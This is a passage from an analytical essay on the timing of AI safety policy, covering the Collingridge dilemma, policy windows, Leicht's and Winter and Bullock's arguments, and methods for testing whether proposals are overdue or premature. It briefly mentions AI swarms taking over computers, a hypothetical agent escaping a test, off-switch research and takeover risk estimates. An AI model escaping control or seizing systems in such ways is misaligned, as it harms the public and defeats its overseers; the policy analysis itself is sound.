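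Waiting for a worse shock would be reckless if the danger is growing. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm with greater abilities could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. On that view, people should treat a small breach as a warning and act on it while the harm is still small.

A crisis can also help pass a bill that is already written, whether or not the bill would have prevented the crisis. Senator Estes Kefauver introduced a drug bill in the US Congress in 1961. The next year it was revived by the scandal over thalidomide, which had caused malformations in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. The resulting law required drug companies to prove that new medicines work. Many people would say the result was good, but this requirement would not have stopped thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. The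 American regulator had already kept the drug off the market because of doubts about its safety.

Campaigners who publicise every incident may make companies less willing to report them. OpenAI searched its own records and informed more than 100 organisations, and within weeks California cited 80 incidents in a lawsuit. Other companies could respond by searching their own records less carefully. State laws that require developers to report serious incidents only partly prevent this.

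## What it costs to act too early or too late

Campaigners who wait for a worse incident will know more about what a safety rule should do, but they will face a larger and richer industry. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, control has become "costly and slow", a phrase of his that Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018).

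### Collingridge's dilemma

Collingridge's example was the car. Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* that in 1908 people could still have changed the design and use of cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the problems with leaded petrol. Everyone can see those effects today, but so much else depends on the car that changing it means changing other technologies too.

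Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would help. He advised people to prefer decisions whose mistakes they would notice quickly and could easily undo. He called this property corrigibility, a word that AI researchers later applied to machines. He also recommended keeping several technical options open and managing how entrenched each one becomes. Genus and Stirling find that later writers cite the dilemma much more often than they engage with his remedies.

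Croy objects that corrigibility costs money, as Collingridge admitted, and that nobody can decide how much to spend on it without some idea of how likely and how serious mistakes will be. In 1908, for example, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution. Croy seems right that Collingridge's advice is unusable without some forecasting. Croy also thinks some forecasting is usually possible, because few technologies are completely new. The effects of the electric car were much easier to predict in 1990 than those of the petrol car had been in 1908.

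*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, compares the dilemma with about forty years of experience and finds it less disabling than it sounds. Rich democracies have controlled many technological risks fairly well, partly because new technologies often do harm in familiar ways. Chemists understand what a pollutant does in the air even if the factory that emits it is new. Regulators still started late, after millions of dirty cars were on the road, and campaigners often failed in their first attempt or two. But they won more easily as the harm grew and engineers brought down the cost of controls.

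Nuclear power and aviation are harder to analyse, because the worst failures are rare and have complicated causes. According to the article, those industries did well because a limited number of competent organisations run the systems and can build in several layers of protection. Frontier AI has a similar advantage as long as only a dozen or so companies can train the largest models. In other respects it resembles the article's difficult cases, which include technologies with diffuse and weakly defined capabilities. The article also warns that letting regulation lag and then catch up works only if the damage is neither sudden nor irreversible.

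Waiting for better knowledge has another weakness, which the article takes from work on fisheries by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters. Nobody knows exactly how many fish people can safely catch, and political pressure leads officials to settle the uncertainty in favour of catching more. If the same happens with AI, officials may learn more each year and still choose the most convenient interpretation of the evidence.

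### Work that must start early

People who work on a risk face a similar problem of timing. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord considered threats to humanity's long-term survival, including AI. He began with what he called nearsightedness, meaning that the further away a danger is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take. Someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer may learn that another danger was worse, that policy mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have solved the problem anyway.

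Other things being equal, work is worth more the later it comes, but Ord gave four reasons to do some of it early. A movement heading in the wrong direction loses less if it changes course sooner. People who acquire skills or political influence early have longer to use them. Early work can also attract money and recruits, and Ord thought an hour spent building a movement could produce a hundred hours of work later. Finally, some research has to be done in stages. He was least sure about this reason, because examples from business suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

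Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, and that work on growth or direction was worth ten times as much. These guesses depend on how far away the danger is. He relied on a survey in which the median expert gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040, or by 2050 among leading AI researchers, which left 25 to 35 years. A movement that grows by 20% a year becomes about 95 times larger in 25 years but only two and a half times larger in five. By Ord's reasoning, anyone who now expects dangerous AI within a few years should do much more direct work and less recruiting.

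Ord also allowed for some early research on the problem itself, to find out whether the danger was credible or to make the subject respectable enough to attract academics. The off-switch papers fit this exception fairly well, because they gave other researchers a defined problem whether or not any company used their mathematics. The distinction also applies to proposals. Writing a detailed rule for testing language models would have been wasted effort in 1990, but a civil servant who learned about computing that year could have helped write one in 2023.

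### A small model of acting or waiting

A simple model with invented numbers shows what the choice depends on. A government can adopt a safety rule now or wait a few years until it understands the technology better. Let *h* be the chance of a disaster while it waits (in earlier sections *h* was the chance of adoption), and let *D* be the damage. A badly designed rule causes a loss *L*, while a well-designed rule prevents the disaster without any loss. The chance of a bad design is *q*₀ now and *q*₁ later.

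Suppose first that even a bad rule prevents the disaster. Acting now then costs *q*₀*L* on average, while waiting costs *hD* + *q*₁*L*, so the government should act now if

*hD* > (*q*₀ − *q*₁)*L*

Let *h* be 0.05, *D* 100, *L* 10, *q*₀ 0.6 and *q*₁ 0.3. The left side is 5 and the right side is 3, so the government should act.

But a bad rule might prevent nothing, for example if companies can comply by filling in forms. Acting early then helps only if the design happens to be good, and the condition becomes

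(1 − *q*₀)*hD* > (*q*₀ − *q*₁)*L*

The left side falls to 2, so the government should wait.

| Average cost | Even a bad rule prevents the disaster | A bad rule prevents nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | 6 | 9 |
| Wait | 8 | 8 |

With these numbers, acting now is better if a bad rule prevents more than a third of the expected damage. Two people who agree about the danger can therefore disagree about timing just because one of them expects a bad rule to prevent more of the damage.

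The model leaves out much, including everything that happens after the wait. Suppose the expected damage in later years is another 20, and a government that adopts a useless rule can never replace it. The average loss is then 21 from acting now and 14 from waiting, so the case for waiting gets stronger. However, this assumes the government will certainly get another chance to act. If the probability of that is below about 36%, acting now is better again.

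The model also leaves out the cost of complying with a good rule, the possibility of amending a bad one, and what officials learn from administering it. It assumes *q*₁ falls by itself, though it will fall only if somebody studies the problem. It adds up costs without accounting for who bears them. Collingridge would have objected to the whole model, because he thought people make early decisions about a technology in ignorance, without usable probabilities.

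When the stakes are very large, the answer depends almost entirely on *D* and *L*, which nobody can measure. If *D* is 1,000, acting now is clearly better in both versions, but similar reasoning would support a rule against almost any catastrophe someone can imagine. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) points out that the losses from regulating could be just as large, since advanced AI might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war. If *L* is also 1,000, the right side becomes 300 and the left side at most 50, so the government should wait.

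### Did the window open too soon?

In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, Anton Leicht (2024) argues that the policy window after ChatGPT opened before most of the truly harmful capabilities existed, so campaigners asked for laws about future models, such as ones that could assist a large cyberattack or escape their operators. He accepted that the evidence for these dangers was strong but thought the attempt to legislate had made later attempts harder. In 2025, he also doubted that anyone knew enough to regulate AI comprehensively.

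To justify strict rules so early, campaigners had to describe frightening possibilities, and officials remembered these better than the qualifications. Some came to see AI-designed pathogens as a more urgent threat than the evidence supported. When studies suggested that the current risk was limited, the campaigners lost credibility. Such laws also impose paperwork and reporting duties years before they bring benefits.

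Safety campaigners' allies also caused them problems. To save the European Union's AI Act from collapse, the campaigners joined a broad coalition whose other demands were unpopular with industry and the right. In California, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed SB 1047, which let critics portray the bill as a way for workers to slow down a competitor. When the leading companies agreed with the campaigners, other critics called it regulatory capture. Many opponents of SB 1047 kept opposing it after its sponsors made concessions, and Leicht expected them to organise faster next time because they now knew one another. He would have put more effort into the AI safety institutes, which attracted little opposition when governments founded them and could advise with authority when the next policy window opened.

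One objection to Leicht's argument, suggested by Collingridge's dilemma, is that the opposition has grown mainly because there is much more money in AI, and that would have happened without SB 1047. Campaigners who waited would have had better evidence but also richer opponents. Leicht can reply that better evidence makes a measure harder to attack, however rich its opponents are. He concedes that his argument is weaker if AI becomes dangerous suddenly, without medium-sized harms first to serve as warnings.

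Events since December 2024 partly support his view. The Hugging Face breach was the kind of medium-sized harm he had in mind, and companies accepted outside evaluators within months of it. But SB 1047, which he listed as a failure, led to SB 53, so the early campaign helped produce a law as well as enemies. The British and American institutes survived, though they were less safe from politics than he had hoped. The American rule on reporting large training runs did not survive.

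His advice also depends on getting a second chance. Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* describes how dramatically policymakers' interest in AI safety has risen and fallen, which is a reason not to count on one. In January 2026, Leicht wrote in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* that he expected little to happen in American policy before the November midterm elections, and a new window after them. But President Trump signed both the White House Accord and an order on the cybersecurity of frontier models before the elections. Even a careful observer can be wrong by several months about when governments will act.

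### Costs to a proposal and costs to safety

Most of the harm Leicht describes falls on proposals and the people who make them. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, its supporters lost standing, but the danger to the public did not immediately increase. The loss of standing reduces safety only if it leads officials to reject a later measure that would have prevented harm. If a failed campaign lowers the chance of adopting such a measure from 40% to 30%, and the measure would prevent 20 units of damage in the model, then expected damage rises by 2 units. That could be more or less than the early attempt might have prevented.

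| What goes wrong | Cost to the proposal | When it becomes a cost to safety |
|---|---|---|
| Discredit | Officials doubt the next version because earlier warnings seemed exaggerated | They reject a measure that would have worked |
| Partisan association | One party opposes it whatever it contains | A new government repeals a useful protection |
| Lock-in | An early design survives after people know how to improve it | The old design protects people less well than the one it blocks |
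| Delay | Often none, and the design may improve | The harm happens first |

It is also hard to tell whether a campaign has discredited safety advice. Leicht says in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* that politicians no longer want neutral experts to explain AI to them and now hear safety advice as one more opinionated pitch. Campaigners may be partly to blame, but politicians treat advice on most contested subjects this way, and AI was bound to become contested as more money and jobs came to depend on it.

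Lock-in is easier to document. Winter and Bullock cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, in which Congress tried to anticipate the future of home taping. The personal computer made the law mostly obsolete almost at once. In 2023 Congress passed only 27 bills that became law, so a mistake in a federal statute may go uncorrected for a long time. An outdated safety law could do more damage than an outdated law about music recordings, because it could leave people exposed while officials believe they have dealt with the danger.

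A proposal can also be adopted and reduce safety. The White House Accord may have done this by giving OpenAI an easier standard to meet, yet it would count as a gain if we measured only adoptions.

### Building capacity before choosing rules

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI recommend "radical optionality" as an alternative to choosing between acting and waiting. They argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now, because nobody knows what transformative AI (AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did) will be able to do or how best to govern it. But they also argue that governments should immediately start building the ability to regulate, because hiring experts and setting up secure testing takes years. In the model's terms, Winter and Bullock want to reduce *q*₁ without risking *L*.

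Their measures include reports from developers to government, protection for whistleblowers, government testing of models, better security against theft, and higher pay for technical staff. They also want agencies rather than legislatures to define which models a law covers. They consider the burden on companies very small. They say the reporting rule proposed by the Biden administration would have required about five companies to send an email every few months.

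Winter and Bullock's proposal is radical because they want governments to spend an almost unlimited amount of money, effort and political capital on it. They argue that even if a measure has a 95% chance of being a waste, a 5% chance of helping with the most important invention in history justifies this. But that reasoning supports every harmless measure equally, so a minister can't use it to choose between them. Ministers have to choose because their government's political capital is limited, even though money may not be the main limit.

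Some critics fear that a government able to regulate AI will do so too readily, or use its powers against its opponents. Winter and Bullock left wider emergency powers out of their plan because, they write, the US Department of War appeared to be abusing emergency powers to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation. They also argue that being good at testing models gives a government few new ways to threaten its citizens. This is convincing for testing and whistleblower protection, but less so for the power to decide by regulation which companies a law covers. To check that power, they rely on oversight by elected politicians.

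People who think the danger is close make the opposite objection, that preparation alone prevents very little. Winter and Bullock accept that preparation may at some point no longer be enough, but they describe that point only in general terms, as when transformative AI is imminent and serious risks are appearing. Collingridge's dilemma applies then too, because that is when companies will have their largest commercial interest in AI. Winter and Bullock advise supporters of stricter rules to back preparatory measures anyway, since they are politically realistic and rule nothing out. That's good advice if a government that passes the small measures remains willing to consider larger ones.

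### Is political will what is missing?

A capable regulator still needs ministers who want to use it. The head of the French think tank CeSIA argues in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) that experts already know enough to act and that governments hold back mainly because few officials believe in the danger. The post estimates that most of the 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. American AI governance has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate, and the post argues that extra effort should go into advocacy.

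Ratings by the organisation SaferAI give some support to the argument that research has stopped being a constraint. Anthropic has the highest score, 35%, and a company that adopted every good practice already in use somewhere in the industry would score 59%. Closing that 24-point gap would need no new ideas. But such a company would still be 41 points short of a full score. Some of those points may depend on known measures that no company has adopted, and some on problems that nobody has solved, so the ratings don't show that the argument is correct.

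The post also cites Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who estimated the risk of AI takeover at about 45% if the world carries on roughly as now, with perhaps ten people in each company trying to implement safety measures, and about 7% under a strong international agreement with enforcement and a slowdown. He later estimated a smaller reduction. These are one forecaster's judgements about two very different worlds, and they provide little evidence of what one more advocate, or even a hundred, would achieve.

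Leicht gives the usual reply, that advocacy can backfire by making the subject partisan or fixing a bad rule in place. The post answers that AI policy is already partisan and the existing rules are already flawed, but this is a weak answer because both could get worse. A better answer is that the post mostly recommends private conversations with officials, advisers and journalists, which carry less risk of a public backlash than a fight over a bill. These conversations work slowly and have to be repeated until the message sinks in. The post cites research in which ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations, and concludes that a single meeting with a busy adviser achieves almost nothing.

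Events may persuade officials faster than advocates can. The introduction to ChinaTalk's *how ai becomes a political crisis*, an interview with Leicht from the summer of 2026, says public attention to AI was very different from six months earlier. If attention keeps rising without much help from campaigners, governments may soon lack workable designs rather than public attention. Attention can also be misdirected. According to the CeSIA post, policymakers still worried about the wrong risks after Anthropic's Fable 5 model caught their attention, and the G7's latest ministerial declaration failed to mention loss of control.

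Political will still matters after a law has passed. According to the post, there has been barely any strong enforcement of the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers social media, and the AI Act could likewise lead to no meaningful penalties, even for companies that plainly break it. In the model, a well-designed rule would then prevent nothing.

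## How to test whether a proposal is overdue or premature

When a government ignores a proposal for years, its supporters tend to blame a lack of political will, while its opponents say it came too soon. The history usually fits both explanations. To tell them apart, a researcher needs versions that lead to different predictions, and a set of proposals that includes the ones nobody adopted. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how long AI safety proposals take to be adopted. The closest work is Brian Potter's attempt to date inventions, which Marginal Revolution summarised, and several collections of AI laws, which don't record where the ideas came from.

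### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical readiness | Uptake comes soon after the last missing prerequisite appears | Nothing is missing for years, and still nobody adopts the proposal |
| Policy windows | Governments adopt unrelated proposals together, soon after a shock | Adoptions come at a steady rate whatever is in the news |
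| Interests | Uptake follows a fall in cost or the arrival of a powerful sponsor | An expensive measure with no sponsor passes anyway |
| Independent invention | People who have not read one another state the proposal several times before anyone adopts it | Every later statement traces back to one author |

If an AI agent escaped from a test, any theory could explain why containment then improved. Kingdon's model also predicts that the escape will help unrelated measures, meaning those that would not have prevented it, as the thalidomide scandal helped a rule requiring proof that drugs work.

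Independent invention concerns when people have an idea, so it is compatible with either explanation of uptake. Those explanations, technical readiness and policy windows, sometimes predict different timing for the same proposal. The American rule on reporting large training runs was technically ready in January 2020, when Kaplan and his colleagues published their scaling laws. It arrived 45 months later, eleven months after ChatGPT and within four days of three other measures. That timing fits a prediction that measures would cluster after a shock, but not a prediction of uptake within two years of readiness. If a defender of technical readiness had predicted only that uptake would come "soon", they could still claim that 45 months qualifies, so the predicted interval has to be written down before anyone looks at the dates.

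Even then, researchers can't use timing to separate causes that occur together, as several did in the middle of 2026. They need to compare many proposals, preferably ones that became ready, were affected by a shock and found a sponsor in different years.

### The proposals nobody adopted

Suppose people put forward 100 proposals on the same day and a researcher follows them for three years. Institutions adopt ten, after an average of 18 months, and ignore the other 90. A historian who studies only the ten will report a typical lag of 18 months.

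Counting the proposals that were not adopted makes the estimated wait much longer. The ten adopted proposals waited a total of 15 years and the other 90 waited 270, so there were ten adoptions in 285 years of waiting, or about 3.5% a year. If that rate stayed constant, the average wait would be more than 28 years.

Leaving out the failures also distorts conclusions about why proposals succeed. If all ten successful proposals had a sponsor in the legislature, sponsorship will look decisive, even if 80 of the 90 that failed had one too. A list of measures that governments adopted after ChatGPT has this problem, even if many of them had early precursors. Starting from a list made before the outcomes were known avoids the problem.

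### Following a 2023 list forward

*Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, is the best candidate. It dates from late 2023, since it cites the American executive order of that October. Its last part collects concrete proposals, from temporary pauses and licences to a "CERN for AI" and a treaty capping the computation anyone may use. The review does not rank them, which is useful because a list of an expert's favourites would probably contain too many that the expert expected to succeed.

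The review captures at best about 70% of the relevant work, by its author's estimate, and mostly omits unpublished papers. Proposals that advisers make to officials in private may succeed more often than published ones, so the list may understate the rate of uptake.

Many entries also need rewriting before anyone can track their adoption. Some, such as the "Benevolent AGI Treaty", are little more than a name. The entry on licensing combines safety standards, registration and reporting, and enforcement, which could each have a separate history. The researcher then has to decide what counts as adoption, and anyone starting now already knows much of what happened, which could bias the decision. One precaution is to borrow criteria that others wrote for another purpose. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), for example, gives a country credit if "mandatory obligations for general-purpose,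 generative or frontier AI models are in force". This works for laws, but it would give no credit for voluntary company policies, so companies need a separate rule.

The table tries this on six entries.

| Entry on the 2023 list | What counts as uptake | First uptake, as of early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible scaling policies | A frontier developer publishes danger thresholds with matching safeguards | Anthropic, September 2023 |
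| Reporting by frontier developers | A government legally requires the reports | United States, October 2023 (revoked in January 2025) |
| Licensing | A law in force bans training a frontier model without a licence | None found |
| Coordinated pauses | Two or more frontier developers stop training under a shared agreement | None found |
| Confidence-building measures | Two rival governments agree on a particular measure for AI | United States and China, September 2026 |
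| Global compute cap | A treaty containing a cap comes into force | None found |

Scaling policies and reporting rules already had an adopter when the review appeared, so they can't count as later successes. Governments have adopted one of the other four. That result can't be used to estimate an adoption rate, because these six entries were chosen for their well-known histories. A proper study would follow every entry or a random sample.

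The US–China entry shows why a researcher has to define uptake before seeing the dates. The table dates uptake from the agreement to set up a channel for AI incidents. If uptake requires a working channel, it has not happened. If the statement by Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons counts, uptake came in November 2024, about a year after the list. A researcher who chooses among these criteria after seeing the dates can make governments look quick, slow or inactive.

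A new list of proposals would make a cleaner test, because its adoption criteria could be set before anyone knew the outcome. If someone published the list and criteria now, researchers could check the list in 2030.

### What AGORA can add

The AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA) is a public collection of AI laws, regulations and standards, kept at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It held 168 fully annotated documents when Arnold, Schiff and colleagues described it in *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)* in 2024, and it has since grown to more than 1,000, according to CSET's *Expanded collaboration to boost critical AI governance data and tracking tool*. Each record has fields for the date of proposal, the latest status (proposed, enacted or defunct) and the date of that status, according to the Emerging Technology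 Observatory's *Documentation*.

AGORA is valuable for this purpose because it includes failed proposals. The MIT AI Risk Initiative used a language model to pick out the documents that impose, or would impose, legal obligations. Of these, 43% were enacted, 46% were defunct and the rest were still proposals. The true failure rate is probably higher, because the archive's staff at first concentrated on adopted US federal measures. They now aim to include every federal bill on AI since 2020, but still collect state and foreign documents case by case.

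A proposal enters the AGORA archive only when it becomes an official document. Someone could combine the archive with the 2023 list to measure the time from a paper to the first bill, and then from the bill to a law. The archive has few company policies so far, and it excludes laws that are not specifically about AI, so a ruling that held a developer liable under ordinary negligence law would not appear in it.

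The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AGORA Dataset* (2026) keeps only the latest status of each measure, so if a government adopts a measure and later revokes it, a researcher may have to look elsewhere for the date of adoption. Older copies of the data can help. The 2026 dataset cited here is version 1.30.0, from June. Naming the version in advance prevents researchers from later switching to one that gives a result they prefer.

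Another mistake is to treat a bill as a single proposal. SB 1047 failed, but its requirement for a safety plan became law in SB 53. AGORA's staff divide many documents into segments and tag each segment by theme, which makes it easier to follow one provision from bill to bill. The tags are fairly reliable. When two pairs of annotators separately tagged 21 documents, their agreement averaged 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect, though it was as low as 0.43 for some tags.

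A law can also mention a measure without requiring much. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) used AGORA to see how well federal documents cover different parts of the economy, and it separated passing mentions from clear procedures. A similar scale for safety measures would keep researchers from counting a sentence in a preamble as adoption.

Arnold and his co-authors write that AGORA could help to answer questions including what might explain "the adoption, or lack thereof, of proposed policies". That question still seems to be open for safety proposals.

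### Delayed recognition in citations

Yearly citation counts can show when researchers noticed an idea. Bibliometricians, who study patterns in scientific publishing, call a paper a "sleeping beauty" if hardly anyone cites it for years and many people cite it later. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015) devised a measure of this in *Defining and identifying sleeping beauties in science* and applied it to 22 million papers.

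The only input is the number of citations a paper receives each year. Let *c*₀ be the count in the year of publication and *c*ₘ the highest yearly count, which comes *m* years later. Draw a straight line between them. The "beauty coefficient" *B* adds up how far each year's count, *c*ₜ, falls below the line, after dividing each gap by that year's count (or by 1 if the count is zero):

*B* = Σ [*c*₀ + (*c*ₘ − *c*₀)*t*/*m* − *c*ₜ] / max(1, *c*ₜ), for *t* from 0 to *m*

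Suppose that nobody cites a paper for four years and then ten people do.

| Year (*t*) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Height of the line | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 | 10 |
| Contribution to *B* | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 15. A paper whose citations rise steadily (2, 4, 6, 8, 10) lies exactly on its line and scores 0. The method also gives a date of awakening, the year when the count is furthest below the line (year 3 in the table).

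A score of 15 is tiny compared with those of the top 15 articles found by Ke and his colleagues, which all scored above 2,000 according to *Delayed Recognition*. The paper also points out that users still have to decide what score counts as delayed, although the formula has no adjustable settings. Researchers can compare a paper with others of the same age using the open database *SciSciNet*, which provides coefficients for about 52.7 million articles.

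A paper with two equal citation peaks has two values of *B*. If the paper in the table collects ten more citations the next year, *B* is 15 measured to the earlier peak and 11.8 measured to the later one. *Forsaking your own* (2025) found this in a 1980 paper on delayed recognition by Eugene Garfield, a pioneer of citation indexing. Garfield's paper peaked at 19 citations in both 2018 and 2023, and both peaks gave an awakening 26 years after publication. Its citations rose after Anthony van Raan popularised the name "sleeping beauty" in 2004, and about 75% of the later ones came from works that also cited van Raan. A late rise in citations may therefore come more from the popularity of a later work than from new interest in the original.

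The AI field has grown so much that almost any old paper will show a late rise in citations unless the researcher adjusts for the number of papers published each year. Many safety proposals also first appear in blog posts and policy briefs, which citation databases cover poorly.

The coefficient can't tell premature proposals from overdue ones either. A paper ignored for four years scores 15 whether nobody could use it yet or everybody was wrong to ignore it. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* reports that the chance of awakening from a deep sleep falls rapidly as the sleep gets longer, so long neglect doesn't suggest that recognition is coming. Filippo Radicchi, one of Ke's co-authors, guessed in Nature (2015) that a paper without citations after ten years would never get any.

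### Estimating the yearly chance of uptake

Medical researchers often study how long patients survive, and they have to include those who are still alive when the study ends. Proposals that are still waiting present the same problem, and a hazard model can handle it. The British statistician David Cox introduced the usual form in 1972:

*h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) exp(*b*·*x*(*t*))

Here *h*(*t*) is roughly the chance that an institution adopts a proposal in year *t* if none has adopted it before. The baseline *h*₀(*t*) is the chance for a proposal of that age with no conditions in its favour. *x*(*t*) lists the conditions in that year, for example 1 if all the prerequisites exist and 0 if they don't. Each condition has a weight in *b*, which the researcher estimates from the data, and the exponential turns the weights into multipliers on the baseline.

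Suppose the baseline chance of adoption is 2% a year, and the weights are 1.1 for readiness and 0.7 each for a recent shock and a sponsor. Readiness then roughly triples the chance, and a recent shock and a sponsor each roughly double it. A ready proposal has a 6% chance each year, which rises to 12% just after a shock and 24% if it also has a sponsor. Fitting the model tests the explanations against each other, because if only readiness mattered, the estimated weights for shocks and sponsors would be close to zero.

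The model's input has one row per proposal per year, including proposals that nobody has ever adopted. Besides estimating the weights, the model can be used to judge how unusual a particular wait is. If each ready proposal has a 6% chance of being adopted each year, 54% will still be waiting after ten years, so a wait of that length would be ordinary. It would take 37 years for 90% to be adopted.

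Crawford proposed something similar for inventions in The Roots of Progress. He treated innovation as a random process that runs faster when demand is strong and many capable people have money and time. He thought an economics student could fit such a model to data and find the inventions that were really overdue. Political scientists already do this with policies. In 1990 Frances Stokes Berry and William Berry used a related method to study when American states adopted lotteries, and found that a state was more likely to adopt one if its neighbours had.

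AI safety may not have enough adoptions yet to fit a model of when proposals are adopted. A common rule of thumb is to have about ten adoptions for each condition in the model, so three conditions would need 30. The same few companies also make many of the decisions and watch one another, so ten adoptions may provide much less information than ten independent ones.

A hazard model can also mislead if proposals differ in ways nobody recorded. Suppose half of them are easy to adopt, with a 50% chance of adoption each year, and half are hard, with a 2% chance. The average chance is 26% in the first year. After three years most of the easy ones have been adopted, and the average for the rest is about 8%. Proposals seem to become less likely to be adopted as they age, although no proposal's chance has changed. The same effect may explain some of the pattern in sleeping beauties.

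### Comparing places that face the same technology

The same leading models are available in most rich countries at about the same time, so if one government adopts a measure years before another, differences in technology probably aren't the reason. Ogburn's theory of cultural lag has difficulty explaining Germany's early adoption of accident insurance for the same reason.

The test compares when several places adopted the same measure, to find how much of the delay technology doesn't explain. If one government adopted the measure early and it worked, similar governments could probably have done so too. If no government adopted it, under many kinds of politics, they may all have lacked the same prerequisite.

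The hard part is making sure the measures are the same. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) records the status and publication date of 101 laws, policies and similar documents. For duties to report incidents, it also records who must receive the report, and quotes the wording on what triggers the duty and how soon the report is due. A researcher can therefore check whether two countries with "incident reporting" require anything similar.

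Governments also copy one another, which weakens the comparison. Several countries founded AI safety institutes soon after Britain, but they may have been following its example, so they are not separate tests of whether the time was right. Countries with access to the same technology can also differ in their ability to govern it. Britain could give its institute time on a supercomputer, which many countries could not do.

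Comparing companies raises similar problems, and there are fewer cases to compare. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, differ in so many ways that it's hard to say why one gave outside evaluators more access than the other after the 2026 incidents.

### Dating the prerequisites

To use a hazard model, somebody has to judge when each proposal became ready. Potter's method could be adapted for this, but it would need a different definition of success. Potter, as quoted in Marcellus' *How long do we wait for new inventions*, asked whether a team could have built a working example, regardless of whether it would have been practical or worth the cost. Crawford thinks that a device too weak, expensive or unreliable to use is only a prototype. Crawford's standard suits safety measures better, because a rule doesn't protect anyone if officials can't enforce it.

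An adapted procedure for experts or AI models could have five steps:

1. Write down one version of the proposal, what it has to achieve and how anyone would check compliance.
2. Remove names, dates and hints about later adoption, and mix in proposals that nobody adopted.
3. Ask one group of raters to list the prerequisites. Ask a second group, who have not seen the proposal, to date each one from documents of the time.
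4. Collect two dates, the earliest at which a capable body could have carried out the measure with some luck, and the earliest at which it would have been straightforward.
5. Repeat the exercise with other raters, and publish the whole spread of answers.

The two groups are meant to keep raters from choosing a prerequisite because it appeared just before adoption. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas, and told some of them how it ended. Several of the endings were false. People tended to rate the ending they were given as more likely to have happened, and mostly did not notice its influence.

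As a check, a researcher could give some raters a false adoption date and tell them the truth afterwards. If their estimates of when a proposal became ready move towards the false date, they are reasoning backwards from the date they were given, and their estimates are unreliable.

AI models are cheap enough to rate hundreds of proposals, but their training data include the outcomes, so hindsight can bias the ratings. For recent proposals, a researcher can avoid this by using an older model whose training data end before the adoption. For a proposal from 1970, somebody would have to train a model only on documents from before that year. Commercial models' judgements of AI policies also vary with the prompt and the model, according to *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026). Agreement between several models isn't strong evidence, because they were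 trained on much the same texts.

### Deciding between overdue, premature and neither

The raters' two dates make a fairly strict rule possible. The rule must also allow for the time a competent body takes to set something up. Three years is generous for an office or a reporting duty, since Britain turned its taskforce into an institute within months, but a treaty would need longer.

| Verdict | Result that would support it |
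|---|---|
| Premature when stated | A named prerequisite was missing even on the earlier date, and people who tried without it failed |
| Overdue in adoption | Everything was available even on the later date, more than three years then passed after somebody had stated the proposal, and a trial or an early adopter shows that it would have done some good |
| Neither | Everything was available when somebody stated the proposal, and a suitable body adopted it within three years |

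If a case fits none of these descriptions, nobody can tell whether the proposal is overdue or premature. A proposal can also be premature when someone makes it and overdue decades later.

A proposal is overdue if adopting it earlier was possible and useful. The hazard model shows only whether a proposal is late compared with others, so it should not determine how long a proposal can wait before it counts as overdue. Where governments habitually ignore dangers, long waits are normal, and no proposal would count as overdue under a rule that considered only unusually long waits.

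### Good's association

Good's 1970 proposal needs two verdicts, because an association for considering intelligent machines and a state laboratory for testing them have different prerequisites.

The association needed people willing to discuss the question and something for them to work on. Both existed in 1970, since Good was already reasoning about why switching off a machine might fail. The earliest organisation that clearly resembles what he wanted is probably the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and others founded under another name in 2000. It first planned to build such a machine and turned to the dangers a few years later. The wait was therefore at least 30 years, far longer than any reasonable allowance.

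Showing that an association would have done some good is harder, because nobody tried one in the 1970s. The off-switch papers offer indirect evidence. The central calculation in *The Off-Switch Game* uses decision theory that economists had by the 1950s, so a few mathematicians in 1975 could have proved that a machine uncertain about its owner's wishes has a reason to let the owner switch it off. The result about interruptions and Q-learning could not have been proved before 1989, when Christopher Watkins introduced Q-learning. An early proof might have gone unread for decades, as Mendel's laws did, but it would also have given the field a defined problem some forty years sooner. On this evidence the association was overdue, though the case would be stronger if anyone had achieved something similar at the time.

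The proposed testing laboratory was premature in 1970, when there were no general-purpose models to test. Reasonable dates for readiness run from about 2020, when large language models first showed a wide range of abilities, to 2023. The rule counts delay from the later date, so Britain's institute, which opened in 2023, was not overdue. The comparison between countries supports this conclusion, since no government founded such a laboratory in the five decades before ChatGPT and several did within two years of it. But officials in every country also disbelieved in the danger, and that could have produced the same pattern.

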